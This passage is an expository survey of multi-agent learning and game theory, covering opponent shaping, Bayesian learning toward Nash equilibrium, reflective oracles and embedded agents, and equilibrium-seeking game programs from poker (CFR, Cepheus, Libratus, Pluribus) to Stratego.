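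Juan Duque and co-workers' Advantage Alignment (2025) builds reciprocity into the learning rule. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the modified advantage, which for two agents is

A*ᵢ(t) = Aᵢ(t) + βγ [Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aᵢ(k)] Aⱼ(t),

where the sum runs over earlier rounds k, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping. If the past has gone well for agent i, it favours actions that help agent j, and otherwise actions that hurt j. Say an action costs i 1 and gives j 3, and βγ is 0.5. If i's past advantages add up to 2, the modified advantage is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, so i learns to help. If they add up to −2, it is −4.

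### How extortion can lead to cooperation

Methods that teach agents to exploit naive learners, surprisingly, also lead to cooperation. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. They first trained "learning-aware" agents, which watch their opponents learn over many games, against naive learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma. These agents learned to extort. When two extorters then trained against each other, both became cooperative, because an extortion strategy rewards the other player for cooperating more.

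A group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, but a group that also included naive learners learned to cooperate, even when its members started out always defecting. The naive learners gave the learning-aware agents a reason to switch from defection to extortion, and encounters between extorters then led them to cooperate.

This also explains why LOLA works. A LOLA agent models its opponent as a naive learner that starts from the opponent's current policy. If the agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, the modeled learner still resembles the real opponent, which may be an extorter. Meulemans and colleagues found that when LOLA agents looked 20 steps ahead, they tried to extort each other and received little reward.

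Their method, COALA-PG, does not need access to the opponent's policy or learning rule. A naive learner typically updates on a large batch of games at once, so one action in one game has little effect on what it learns. COALA-PG adds up these effects across the batch, while M-FOS puts too much weight on the current game. With the same neural network, agents trained by COALA-PG learned to cooperate with one another in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while those trained by the M-FOS rule ended up defecting.

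Meulemans and colleagues also tested CleanUp-lite, in which two players pick apples that grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. The players can also "zap" each other, which freezes the victim for a while. The COALA-PG agents got naive learners to do most of the cleaning, but the learners still earned more than they did against agents trained by the other methods. When COALA-PG agents played each other, they divided the cleaning more fairly and zapped less.

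In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed the division between naive and learning-aware agents. They trained neural networks on 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against randomly generated strategies that reacted only to the previous round. Nobody told the networks which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to work it out during the game and adjust without any change to their weights.

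Another agent can exploit that adjustment just as it can exploit ordinary learning. When Weis and colleagues froze such a network and trained a new one against it, the new network learned to extort it. Two extorters trained against each other became more cooperative, and training against the full mixture of opponents led to cooperation across ten training runs. When the researchers removed the random strategies, or told the networks who their opponents were, the networks ended up defecting. They no longer had to infer an opponent's strategy, so they did not develop the adaptive behaviour that makes shaping possible.

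These results come from one small game, and one of the two training methods was sometimes unstable. Some pairs of extorters trained by that method began to cooperate and later went back to defecting.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) returns to an agent that acts more like a teacher. The agent predicts how the other player will respond to each action and uses its own payoff estimates to judge how good the result would be for that player. It learns one policy that adds this estimate to its own payoff and another that subtracts it, and switches between them depending on how cooperative the other player seems. Once trained and frozen, the agent could teach cooperation to standard learners that would otherwise have defected. The method assumes that both players have the same actions and similar incentives.

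### When shapers meet

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament of shaping methods, including its own, DUOS. DUOS uses a neural network that observes each match and determines how to change the agent's policy, trained to maximise the agent's total reward over a long series of matches. Another entrant, SHAPER, is a single network that acts on the history of all its matches with an opponent. The table omits some entrants, and each column runs from 0 for the worst entrant in that game to 1 for the best.

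| Method | What it uses about the opponent | Prisoner's Dilemma, against others | Prisoner's Dilemma, against a copy | Chicken, against others | Chicken, against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Observed play | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| LOLA with an opponent model | Observed play, payoffs and an assumed learning rule | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| SHAPER | Observed play | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
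| M-FOS | The opponent's policy | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Naive learner | The opponent's policy | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

In Chicken, SHAPER and M-FOS became the bullies Stone had warned about. They kept driving straight, crashed into each other and into DUOS, and did worse than a naive learner. Lee and colleagues suspect this happened because both had trained only against naive learners. M-FOS agents that trained against each other did cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

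DUOS exploited naive learners too. By the end of a series in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When the researchers replayed each series with DUOS using its final policy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the exploitation depended on how DUOS changed its policy over time. Copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds. But in the Coin Game, DUOS learned an almost ordinary learning rule and finished third of five.

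The ranking is provisional because Lee and colleagues built the competing methods from published descriptions or code, and left out Advantage Alignment after their version failed to match its published results. The tournament still weakens the objection that a shaper must know its opponent's learning rule, because DUOS and SHAPER use only what they observe during play. But both learned to shape by training against particular kinds of opponents, and SHAPER's results in Chicken suggest what can happen when a shaper faces a different kind.

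The objection that shaping is extortion is harder to answer. Shaping leaves some learners better off, such as the one that gets 1.91 instead of 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and others worse off, such as the column player who gets 0.8 instead of 1 in the teaching game. Avoiding swap regret would not help the column player, because it only prevents the teacher from earning more than the leader's payoff.

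Mutual shaping may also be fragile. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studies agents that sometimes make a move they did not intend. If two agents try to infer each other's intentions, one may mistake an accidental defection for hostility and retaliate. The other then correctly concludes that the retaliation was deliberate and retaliates too, and cooperation can collapse. The damage is temporary against tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat forms no beliefs about its opponent.

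Even without shaping, differences in learning rates can determine whether selfish learners in a population playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma all end up defecting or reach stable, nearly full cooperation (*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, 2026).

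## Do agents that model each other end up in Nash equilibrium anyway?

Suppose every player in a repeated game predicts the others correctly and plays a best response to that prediction. Each strategy is then a best response to the strategies the others actually use, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. So if opponent modelling worked well enough for all the players at once, it would lead to equilibrium instead of replacing it. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, found conditions under which it does. Much of the later work is about whether any players could meet those conditions.

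### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

The players repeat a game forever, discount future payoffs, know their own payoffs and see everyone's past actions. Each player starts with a belief, a probability distribution over the strategies the others might use in the repeated game. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and always play a best response to them.

The important condition is absolute continuity, which requires a player's belief to give positive probability to everything that has positive probability under the strategies actually in use. A belief meets this condition if it contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the others' real strategies positive probability, however small. Kalai and Lehrer proved that when the condition holds, the players' forecasts become accurate and play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

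*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player thinks the other is using a version of grim trigger that cooperates until round k or until its opponent defects, and defects from then on. One version never defects first.

To put numbers on this, take payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9. A player gives probability 0.2 to an opponent who never defects first and 0.8 × (1/2)ᵏ to one who plans to defect in round k. Each round of mutual cooperation rules out one of the planned dates:

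| Rounds of cooperation so far | Probability that the opponent never defects first | Forecast chance of defection next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 89% | 6% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.2% |

At the start, cooperating until the other player defects is worth 14.7, and defecting at once is worth 12.4. Two players with these beliefs therefore cooperate forever, and their forecasts approach the truth. If the initial 0.2 were 0.05, with the rest spread in the same way, cooperating would be worth 11.9 and defecting 12.1. Both players would then defect in every round, which is also an equilibrium. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach, because that depends on their initial beliefs.

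The proof relies on a 1962 result by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins about "merging of opinions". Suppose a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give some positive probability w to the opponent's real strategy. Then the ratio of the probability the player gave to any history of play to its true probability is at least w. Each inaccurate forecast lowers the logarithm of this ratio on average, but the ratio can never fall below w, so there is a limit to how often the player can be badly wrong. With w = 0.01 and two actions, the expected number of rounds in which the forecast is off by 10 percentage points or more is at most ln(100)/(2 × 0.1²), or about 230. Blackwell and Dubins's result is stronger, since it covers forecasts of the whole future and not just of the next round.

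Once the players' forecasts are nearly right, a best response to the forecast is nearly a best response to the opponent's actual strategy. The players have then learned from experience the kind of thing that Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem assumes they know from the start. But they reach an equilibrium of the repeated game, and by the folk theorem a repeated game can have a great many equilibria. Kalai and Lehrer's result is therefore not an argument for aiming at an equilibrium of the stage game.

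### Predicting and optimising at the same time

No belief lets a player predict every opponent accurately. For any forecasting rule, an opponent can play Left for certain whenever the rule gives Left a probability of one half or less, and Right for certain otherwise. The forecast is then off by at least half in every round.

A player's beliefs about the other player have to leave some strategies out. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse in a certain sense, each player chooses a strategy that the other was certain they would not use. Including all strategies up to some level of complexity therefore fails, though it seems natural.

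An earlier draft, Nachbar (1996), includes a small example based on matching pennies. Each player thinks that the other always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses a fair coin every round. Say that each possibility has probability 1/3, and that both players happen to show heads in the first round:

1. The row player, who wins if the coins match, now gives probability 2/3 to "always heads" and 1/3 to the coin, and so shows heads again. The column player makes the same calculation and shows tails.
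2. The row player has now seen heads and then tails. Only the coin could have produced both, so the row player becomes certain that the column player is tossing a coin.
3. Against a fair coin every action is a best response, so the row player may as well stay with heads. The column player stays with tails and wins every round from the second onwards.

The row player loses forever even though it makes no error of logic. Each player could have learned to predict any of the three strategies, but none of the three is a best response to a belief that includes them all, because none of them adapts to the opponent. The players actually watch one round and then commit, and that strategy was not on the list. Adding it would not help, because the best response to the longer list would be even more complicated.

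Nachbar's general theorem concerns sets of strategies that are "neutral" between the possible outcomes. A neutral set does not depend on the payoffs, and it treats all players alike and all actions alike. If it contains a strategy, it also contains trivial variants, such as the same strategy with one action always substituted for another. It does not shrink when a player gains an action. For every randomising strategy in the set, there is also a deterministic one that uses only actions the randomising strategy might have played.

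If neither player has a weakly dominant action and both are impatient enough, no beliefs let both players learn to predict every strategy in a neutral set and also find a best response inside it. In matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and the battle of the sexes, this is true however patient the players are.

The reason is clearest in matching pennies. For any deterministic strategy of the row player, some strategy of the column player beats it in every round, and by neutrality the column player's set includes such a strategy. A row player who could learn to predict that strategy would stop losing to it, so the row player's original strategy cannot have been a best response.

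The grim-trigger example is an exception because defection is dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its set of strategies is also not neutral, since it contains grim trigger but not unconditional cooperation. The example also depends on leaving out tit-for-tat. Leike and colleagues point out that adding it would put the best responses outside the set.

Nachbar claimed only that caution about what the opponent might do does not prevent learning from failing, not that failure is certain or even likely. In the matching pennies example, tossing a coin is optimal for both players only if each gives zero probability to the other two strategies from the start. Their beliefs would then be in equilibrium before they had learned anything.

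Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised the result. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replied that its learning requirement is too strong, because players only need to be able to learn what is optimal for their opponents, not everything their opponents might do. Under this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

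### When players do not know each other's payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved an impossibility result that holds whatever the players' initial beliefs and however patient they are. In their example, two people play matching pennies for ice cream, milk shakes and other snacks, so neither knows how much the other values each prize.

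Suppose the row player gets u for matching on heads, 1 for matching on tails and 0 otherwise. Before play begins, u is drawn at random from the range 0.95 to 1.05, and only the row player sees it. Suppose also that both players care only about the present round. If each were certain to play a particular action and each correctly predicted the other's, one of them would want to switch. So if both are good predictors, at least one of them must be randomising.

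A rational row player randomises only when indifferent, which happens only when it forecasts heads with probability exactly 1/(1 + u). After ten rounds there are about a million possible histories, so the forecast can take at most about a million values. Because u can take any value in a continuous range, the probability that any of those forecasts equals 1/(1 + u) is zero. The same argument applies to the column player and to every other round, so in every round at least one player's forecast is badly wrong.

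Players who care about the future are harder to deal with, because they can use threats and patterns that involve no randomising. Foster and Young's theorem covers them too, under these conditions:

- The game is a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses all the actions, with a small random amount added to each payoff. Chance draws these amounts once, from a continuous distribution.
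- The players know the distribution but see only their own payoffs.
- Each player maximises discounted payoff exactly, given their forecasts.
- The forecasts depend only on the actions the players have observed.

For almost all payoffs, it is then certain that at least one player's average squared forecasting error does not shrink to zero, and that play does not come close to any Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. If the random amounts are normally distributed, both failures have positive probability in any finite game. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem still holds, but these players cannot meet its condition on beliefs.

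An outside observer might not notice the failure, because the players' average behaviour can still approach equilibrium, as it does under fictitious play in matching pennies.

Young later identified two conditions the result needs. Players must not know that the payoffs come from a particular finite or countable set, because they could then tailor their forecasts to it. They must also optimise exactly, because otherwise they might randomise without being exactly indifferent. Young considered ignorance of payoffs the more important condition, because a player can hardly know more than a rough range for someone else's payoffs, whereas nobody optimises exactly.

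That is a judgement about which assumption is realistic. The proof depends just as much on exact optimisation, which a designer of software agents can easily give up by adding a little randomness to the agents' choices. Even then, the agents still need a way to find accurate models.

### Hypothesis testing

Foster and Young proposed one in 2003. Each agent treats its model of the opponent as a statistical hypothesis, which it keeps until the evidence goes against it. In Young's summary, an agent that uses a sample of s rounds and a tolerance τ proceeds as follows:

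1. Pick a model at random. A model is a fixed probability for each of the opponent's actions.
2. Play a smoothed best response to the model, which usually chooses the best action but sometimes chooses others.
3. In each round, begin a test with probability 1/s.
4. During a test, record the opponent's actions for s rounds. If their frequencies differ from the model by more than τ, return to step 1. Otherwise keep the model and return to step 2.

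In matching pennies, suppose the row player models the column player as showing heads 80% of the time, and so nearly always shows heads. The column player models the row player as tossing a fair coin, and its smoothed response is to toss one too. When they test their models, the row player sees about 50% heads instead of 80%, and the column player sees nearly 100% instead of 50%. Both reject their models and draw new ones. If both models are close enough to one half, so are both responses, and the players keep their models. With s = 1,000 and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, an agent would reject an exactly correct model of a fair coin by chance less than once in 500 tests.

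The agents are in an approximate equilibrium of the stage game in nearly every round if s is large enough and τ is small enough. If they slowly increase s and reduce τ, their behaviour in any finite game converges in probability to the set of Nash equilibria.

So agents that model each other can reach equilibrium without knowing anything about each other's payoffs. But the guarantee requires all of them to use this method, which, like regret testing, depends on a slow random search. They also reach an equilibrium of the stage game, so two hypothesis testers in the Prisoner's Dilemma end up defecting.

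### Reflective oracles

Other researchers kept the Bayesian players and looked for a set of strategies that contains its own best responses. Finding such a set is known as the grain of truth problem. A player who tries to predict an opponent by simulating the opponent's program never reaches a prediction if that program is simulating the player. Any perfect predictor also faces a version of the liar's paradox, because a program could query the predictor about its own next action and then do the opposite.

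In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Benya Fallenstein and co-workers avoid both difficulties. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that programs can query about whether a given program will output 1 with probability greater than p. The given program may itself query the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is greater than p, and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

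Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules allow the oracle to answer randomly in that case.

Two programs that consult the oracle in matching pennies end up in the mixed equilibrium for the same reason. The row program shows heads if the column program is more likely to show heads than tails, and the column program shows tails if the row program is more likely to show heads. If the row program showed heads more than half the time, the column program would always show tails, so the row program would always show tails too, which is a contradiction. The other unequal cases fail in the same way, so both programs must show heads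 exactly half the time.

Leike and colleagues considered the class of all strategies that a program can compute with the help of a given reflective oracle, which includes every computable strategy. The class also contains a Bayesian mixture over its own strategies and a best response to that mixture, because a program can use the oracle to find which action has the higher value. Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because the class isn't neutral. Its best responses often randomise, and the deterministic strategies that would do equally well are typically outside the class.

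A grain of truth is not enough to ensure Nash equilibrium if the agents also have to learn the game. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. Agent 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, while agent 2 always shows heads. They win 2/3 and 1/3 of the time, although each could win every round by adapting to the other. Neither adapts, because each began with a strong belief that departing from its routine would earn it nothing from then on.

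Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this trap. Such an agent draws a possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. This makes it explore enough to correct a bad initial belief. Leike and colleagues proved that if all the agents use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing an approximate best response approaches 1.

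In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, report that the 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns Bayesian players in a known repeated game. They give a solution and extend the results on unknown games. These results don't contradict Foster and Young, because they cover only computable games. There are only countably many of these, and a payoff drawn from a continuous range is almost certain not to be a computable number.

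These strategies are only "limit-computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right strategy, but nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. The result therefore shows that mutually consistent beliefs are possible, but does not give engineers an algorithm they could run.

The agents must also share an oracle, which helps coordinate them. Suppose two programs each show heads if the other is more likely to show heads. One reflective oracle makes both show heads, another makes both show tails, and a third makes both toss coins. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know. This looks a lot like equilibration before play, and Nachbar wanted a theory of learning that didn't need it.

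### Beliefs about what never happens

Players who predict each other perfectly may still be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. Fudenberg and Levine introduced self-confirming equilibrium in 1993 to describe this. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to beliefs that are correct about everything that happens during play but may be wrong about situations that never arise.

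Suppose Ann can stop, which gives her and Ben 2 each, or pass the move to Ben. Ben can then share, which gives them 3 each, or grab, which gives Ann 0 and Ben 1. Ben would share, but Ann does not know his payoffs and expects him to grab, so she always stops. This outcome is self-confirming, because Ben never gets to move and Ann never sees anything that contradicts her belief. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because Ann would gain by passing.

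Ann could test her belief by passing once. If her discount factor is 0.9 and Ben always makes the same choice, passing either gains her 1 in every round from then on, a discounted total of 10, because he shares, or loses her 2 once because he grabs. She should try it only if she thinks he shares with probability above 1/6. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold falls to about 2%. Fudenberg and Levine write that this kind of active learning "may fail or be inadequate".

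An observer could not tell this case from a Nash equilibrium, since Ann would also stop if Ben really intended to grab. Kalai and Lehrer used the same idea to complete their proof. According to Nachbar, they changed the players' strategies in situations that never arise to match what the other players believed. This produced a true equilibrium with nearly the same path of play.

This repair can fail with three players. Ann and Ben now run a business that pays them 1 each. Ann can quit, and if she stays, Ben can quit. If either quits, an arbitrator awards 3 to one of them and nothing to the other. The arbitrator doesn't know who quit and has no stake in the outcome. Each expects the arbitrator to favour the other, so both stay. Since the arbitrator then never has to decide, neither finds out who was wrong.

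The business does not stay together in any Nash equilibrium. If the arbitrator favours Ann with probability p, she gains by quitting when p is above 1/3, and Ben gains by quitting when p is below 2/3, so at least one of them always gains by quitting. The business survives only because the partners disagree about what the arbitrator would do, and in a Nash equilibrium both would have to be right about that. If the arbitrator knew who had quit, both partners' fears could be correct, and staying could be an equilibrium.

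### Agents that predict themselves

All these results assume that an agent's choice is separate from the world it is predicting. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Its "embedded" agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include the agents themselves, and predict their own actions along with everything else. An agent's choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

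The difference shows when an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Suppose the agent thinks that, whichever choice it makes, the copy will make the same one with probability r. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it expects 3r if it cooperates and r + 5(1 − r) if it defects, so it cooperates if r is above 5/7. At r = 0.9 the two values are 2.7 and 1.4. Nash's condition instead holds the other player's strategy fixed while the agent considers alternatives, so defection is always better.

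Meulemans and colleagues therefore propose new equilibrium concepts. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including beliefs about how its behaviour is linked to that of others. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents respond to the actual similarities between them. Meulemans and colleagues proved that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. They also used reflective oracles to construct idealised agents for which a subjective embedded equilibrium exists. These idealised agents give simpler universes a higher initial probability. A universe with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so the idealised agents start out expecting some similarity.

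Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether it is rational to cooperate with a copy of oneself. Embedded agents follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the best expected outcome given that the agent takes it. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes. It recommends defecting, because the agent's choice does not affect what the copy does.

The subjective version also seems open to the same problem as self-confirming equilibrium. An agent that always cooperates never sees what its partner would do if the agent defected, so two agents could keep cooperating because of a similarity that neither has tested. If two agents always defect, each could likewise keep believing that its partner would defect even if the agent itself cooperated.

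## Where has aiming at equilibrium worked in AI systems, and where has it failed?

Aiming at equilibrium has worked best in two-player poker. A poker program has to randomise, because an opponent who knew it bet only with good cards would fold whenever it bet. Two-player poker is zero-sum, so an equilibrium strategy secures the value of the game against any opponent. Between 2007 and 2017, researchers went from solving simplified versions of the game to beating top professionals, mostly by building on one algorithm.

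### Counterfactual regret minimisation

A poker strategy must specify what to do at every information set, which is everything a player can know when making a decision: their own cards, the public cards and the bets so far. Even Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards, has 288 information sets and more than 10⁸⁶ deterministic strategies. An ordinary no-regret rule would have to track the regret for each of those strategies. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced in 2007, instead tracks one number for each action at each information set. The program plays against itself and repeats these steps:

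1. At each information set, calculate how much more each action would earn than the current strategy does from that point on.
2. Multiply this difference by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring play to that point if the player were trying to get there. Leaving out the player's own probability lets the program keep learning about situations that its current strategy avoids.
3. Add the result to a running total for that action.
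4. In the next round, choose each action with probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, choose all actions equally often.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the player's information sets. The bound on average regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Because average regret approaches zero, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game.

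*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) teaches the method with Kuhn poker. The deck has three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card and may bet one more chip. Suppose player 2 holds the 2 and player 1 has bet. Player 1 must have the 1 or the 3, and each of these deals has probability 1/6. At the start everyone chooses at random, so player 1 bets half the time with either card, and the weight in step 2 is 1/6 × 1/2 + 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/6. Calling is equally likely to win 2 or lose 2, so it averages 0. Folding loses 1, so the current strategy, an even mix of the two, loses 0.5 on average. The totals become 1/6 × 0.5 = 1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding, so in the next round player 2 always calls.

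If player 1 then stopped bluffing, and always bet with the 3 but never with the 1, calling would lose 2. The total for folding would rise by 1/6, to 1/12, and player 2 would call half the time. The players keep adjusting in this way indefinitely, but their average strategies settle. In equilibrium, player 2 calls with the 2 a third of the time. Player 1, when betting at all, bets three times as often with the 3 as with the 1, so calling loses 1 on average, the same as folding. The program learns to bluff through these adjustments, without being told to.

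### Solving a real poker game

In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) describe Cepheus, a program for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, a game with 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets. They used CFR+, a variant of CFR that resets negative regret totals to zero, so that an action that has done badly for a long time can be chosen again as soon as it becomes useful. In their runs, the current strategies approached equilibrium, so the researchers did not need to average strategies across iterations. The computation took 68.5 days on 200 machines.

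Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per hand, whereas always folding loses 750 thousandths. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially solved" because someone who played the perfect counter-strategy at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would still have a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind Cepheus through luck.

They also matched Cepheus against older programs whose exploitability they could calculate:

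| Program | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

The figures support both sides of the dispute about equilibrium. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris 2008 against Cepheus, although a well-informed opponent could have won almost twice as much from Hyperborean as from Polaris. Match results did not reveal this serious weakness, so a designer who worries about such opponents has to measure exploitability directly. But Cepheus won only about 4% of what a best response would have won from Hyperborean 2009, because it does not model its opponent.

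Cepheus still beat people comfortably. Bowling and colleagues ranked 821 online players by their results in half of their games, then measured Cepheus's winnings against them in the other half. Cepheus won 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the best fifth and 225 from the worst, while professionals commonly hope to win 50 from a weaker player. An equilibrium strategy can win a lot without adapting if its opponents make enough mistakes.

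### Poker without bet limits

When players can bet any amount, two-player hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for CFR to visit. Programs used to solve a simplified game with about 10¹⁴ situations and translate the solution back to the full game, but that solution was an equilibrium only of the simplified game. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that four such programs, including top entrants from the 2016 computer poker competition, could be beaten by more than three big blinds a hand, which is more than they would have lost by folding every hand.

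DeepStack computes a strategy afresh whenever it has to act. It remembers the probability that it would have reached this point with each possible hand, and an upper limit on what the opponent could have expected with each of theirs. It then solves the next part of the game so as to keep the opponent within those limits. Beyond a few actions, a neural network estimates what each hand is worth. Moravčík and colleagues proved that exploitability stays below

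k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where ε is the network's error, T is the number of CFR rounds per decision, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. To play at human speed, however, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, and the guarantee then no longer applies. In about 44,000 hands against professionals it won 492 a hand. The method that had found the 3,000-point weaknesses in older programs lost money against it.

In January 2017 Libratus beat four leading poker specialists by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands, and finished ahead of each of them individually. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how Libratus computes a rough strategy for the whole game, works out the details during play, and repairs weak points that its opponents have found. The match lasted 20 days, so the professionals had time to look for them. Low exploitability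 is most valuable in this situation, because the opponents are learning and the program cannot know in advance what they will try.

### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em, so DeepStack's method of tracking every possible hidden poker hand is impractical for Stratego.

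DeepNash, which Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) present in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, learns by self-play without searching ahead. Ordinary learning rules tend to circle an equilibrium, as in matching pennies. DeepNash avoids this by changing the rewards:

1. Give each player a reference strategy, charge them for departing from it, and pay the charge to the opponent so that the game stays zero-sum.
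2. Let both players learn until they settle, which they do in the modified game.
3. Make the strategies they settled on the new references, and start again.

Suppose both players' reference strategies in matching pennies play heads 99.9% of the time. With the settings that Perolat and colleagues chose, the players settle at 89.6% and 26.3% heads in the first cycle. The same calculation gives 47% and 39% in the second cycle and 48% and 50% in the third. The references move towards the equilibrium, and the distortion they cause shrinks.

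The convergence proof covers the idealised procedure. Perolat and colleagues could not check how close DeepNash's neural network came to equilibrium in Stratego, because computing a best response there is intractable. As evidence of its strength, they report that DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on the Gravon website, which put it third in the site's rankings.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, found this evidence weak. By 2022 most strong players had left Gravon, and those who remained did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it.

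Their own program, Ataraxos, played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history. They told him that the program would not adapt to him, spread the games over three weeks, and paid him extra for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. This was a much better test than anonymous matches, because a strong player was looking for weaknesses and could reuse any he found, but 20 games against one person cannot show that a strategy is unexploitable. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

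Ataraxos also limits how far its strategy moves at each step and pulls it towards a random one, strongly at first and weakly later. During a game it guesses the hidden pieces, simulates possible continuations with its own network playing both sides, and adjusts its move. A penalty keeps the adjusted move close to the network's original choice. When Sokota and colleagues removed that penalty, the program's rating fell from 2218 to 1733, below the 2095 it reached without any search. The unrestricted search was finding best responses to the network, which worked against the network's particular habits but failed against other opponents.

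### Winning without an equilibrium algorithm

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used plain policy-gradient learning to reach superhuman play in a real-time strategy game with hidden information. Their agent played against itself and adjusted its policy towards whatever won more games. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Beating people in a two-player zero-sum game therefore doesn't always require a special equilibrium method.

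A program can beat strong human players and still be easy to exploit. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs to defeat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had also learned by self-play. The attackers won more than 97% of games against a version playing at superhuman strength, although amateurs could beat the attackers. A human player later learned their strategy and used it successfully. KataGo was far from equilibrium in positions that its self-play had rarely produced, and its games against strong human players had not exposed this weakness.

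### Six-player poker

With three or more players, even an exact equilibrium strategy guarantees little. Brown and Sandholm illustrated this in 2019 with a game in which several players each choose a spot on a circle and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player computes an equilibrium independently and takes a spot from it, the players will probably not be evenly spaced.

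Their program for six-player no-limit hold'em, Pluribus, used the same kind of algorithm anyway. It computed an overall strategy through self-play with a form of CFR, then searched during play, allowing for opponents who might switch to any of four styles for the rest of a hand. No theorem guaranteed that the result would be close to an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm argued that the goal in such games should be a program that consistently beats human opponents, including elite professionals, rather than a particular solution concept.

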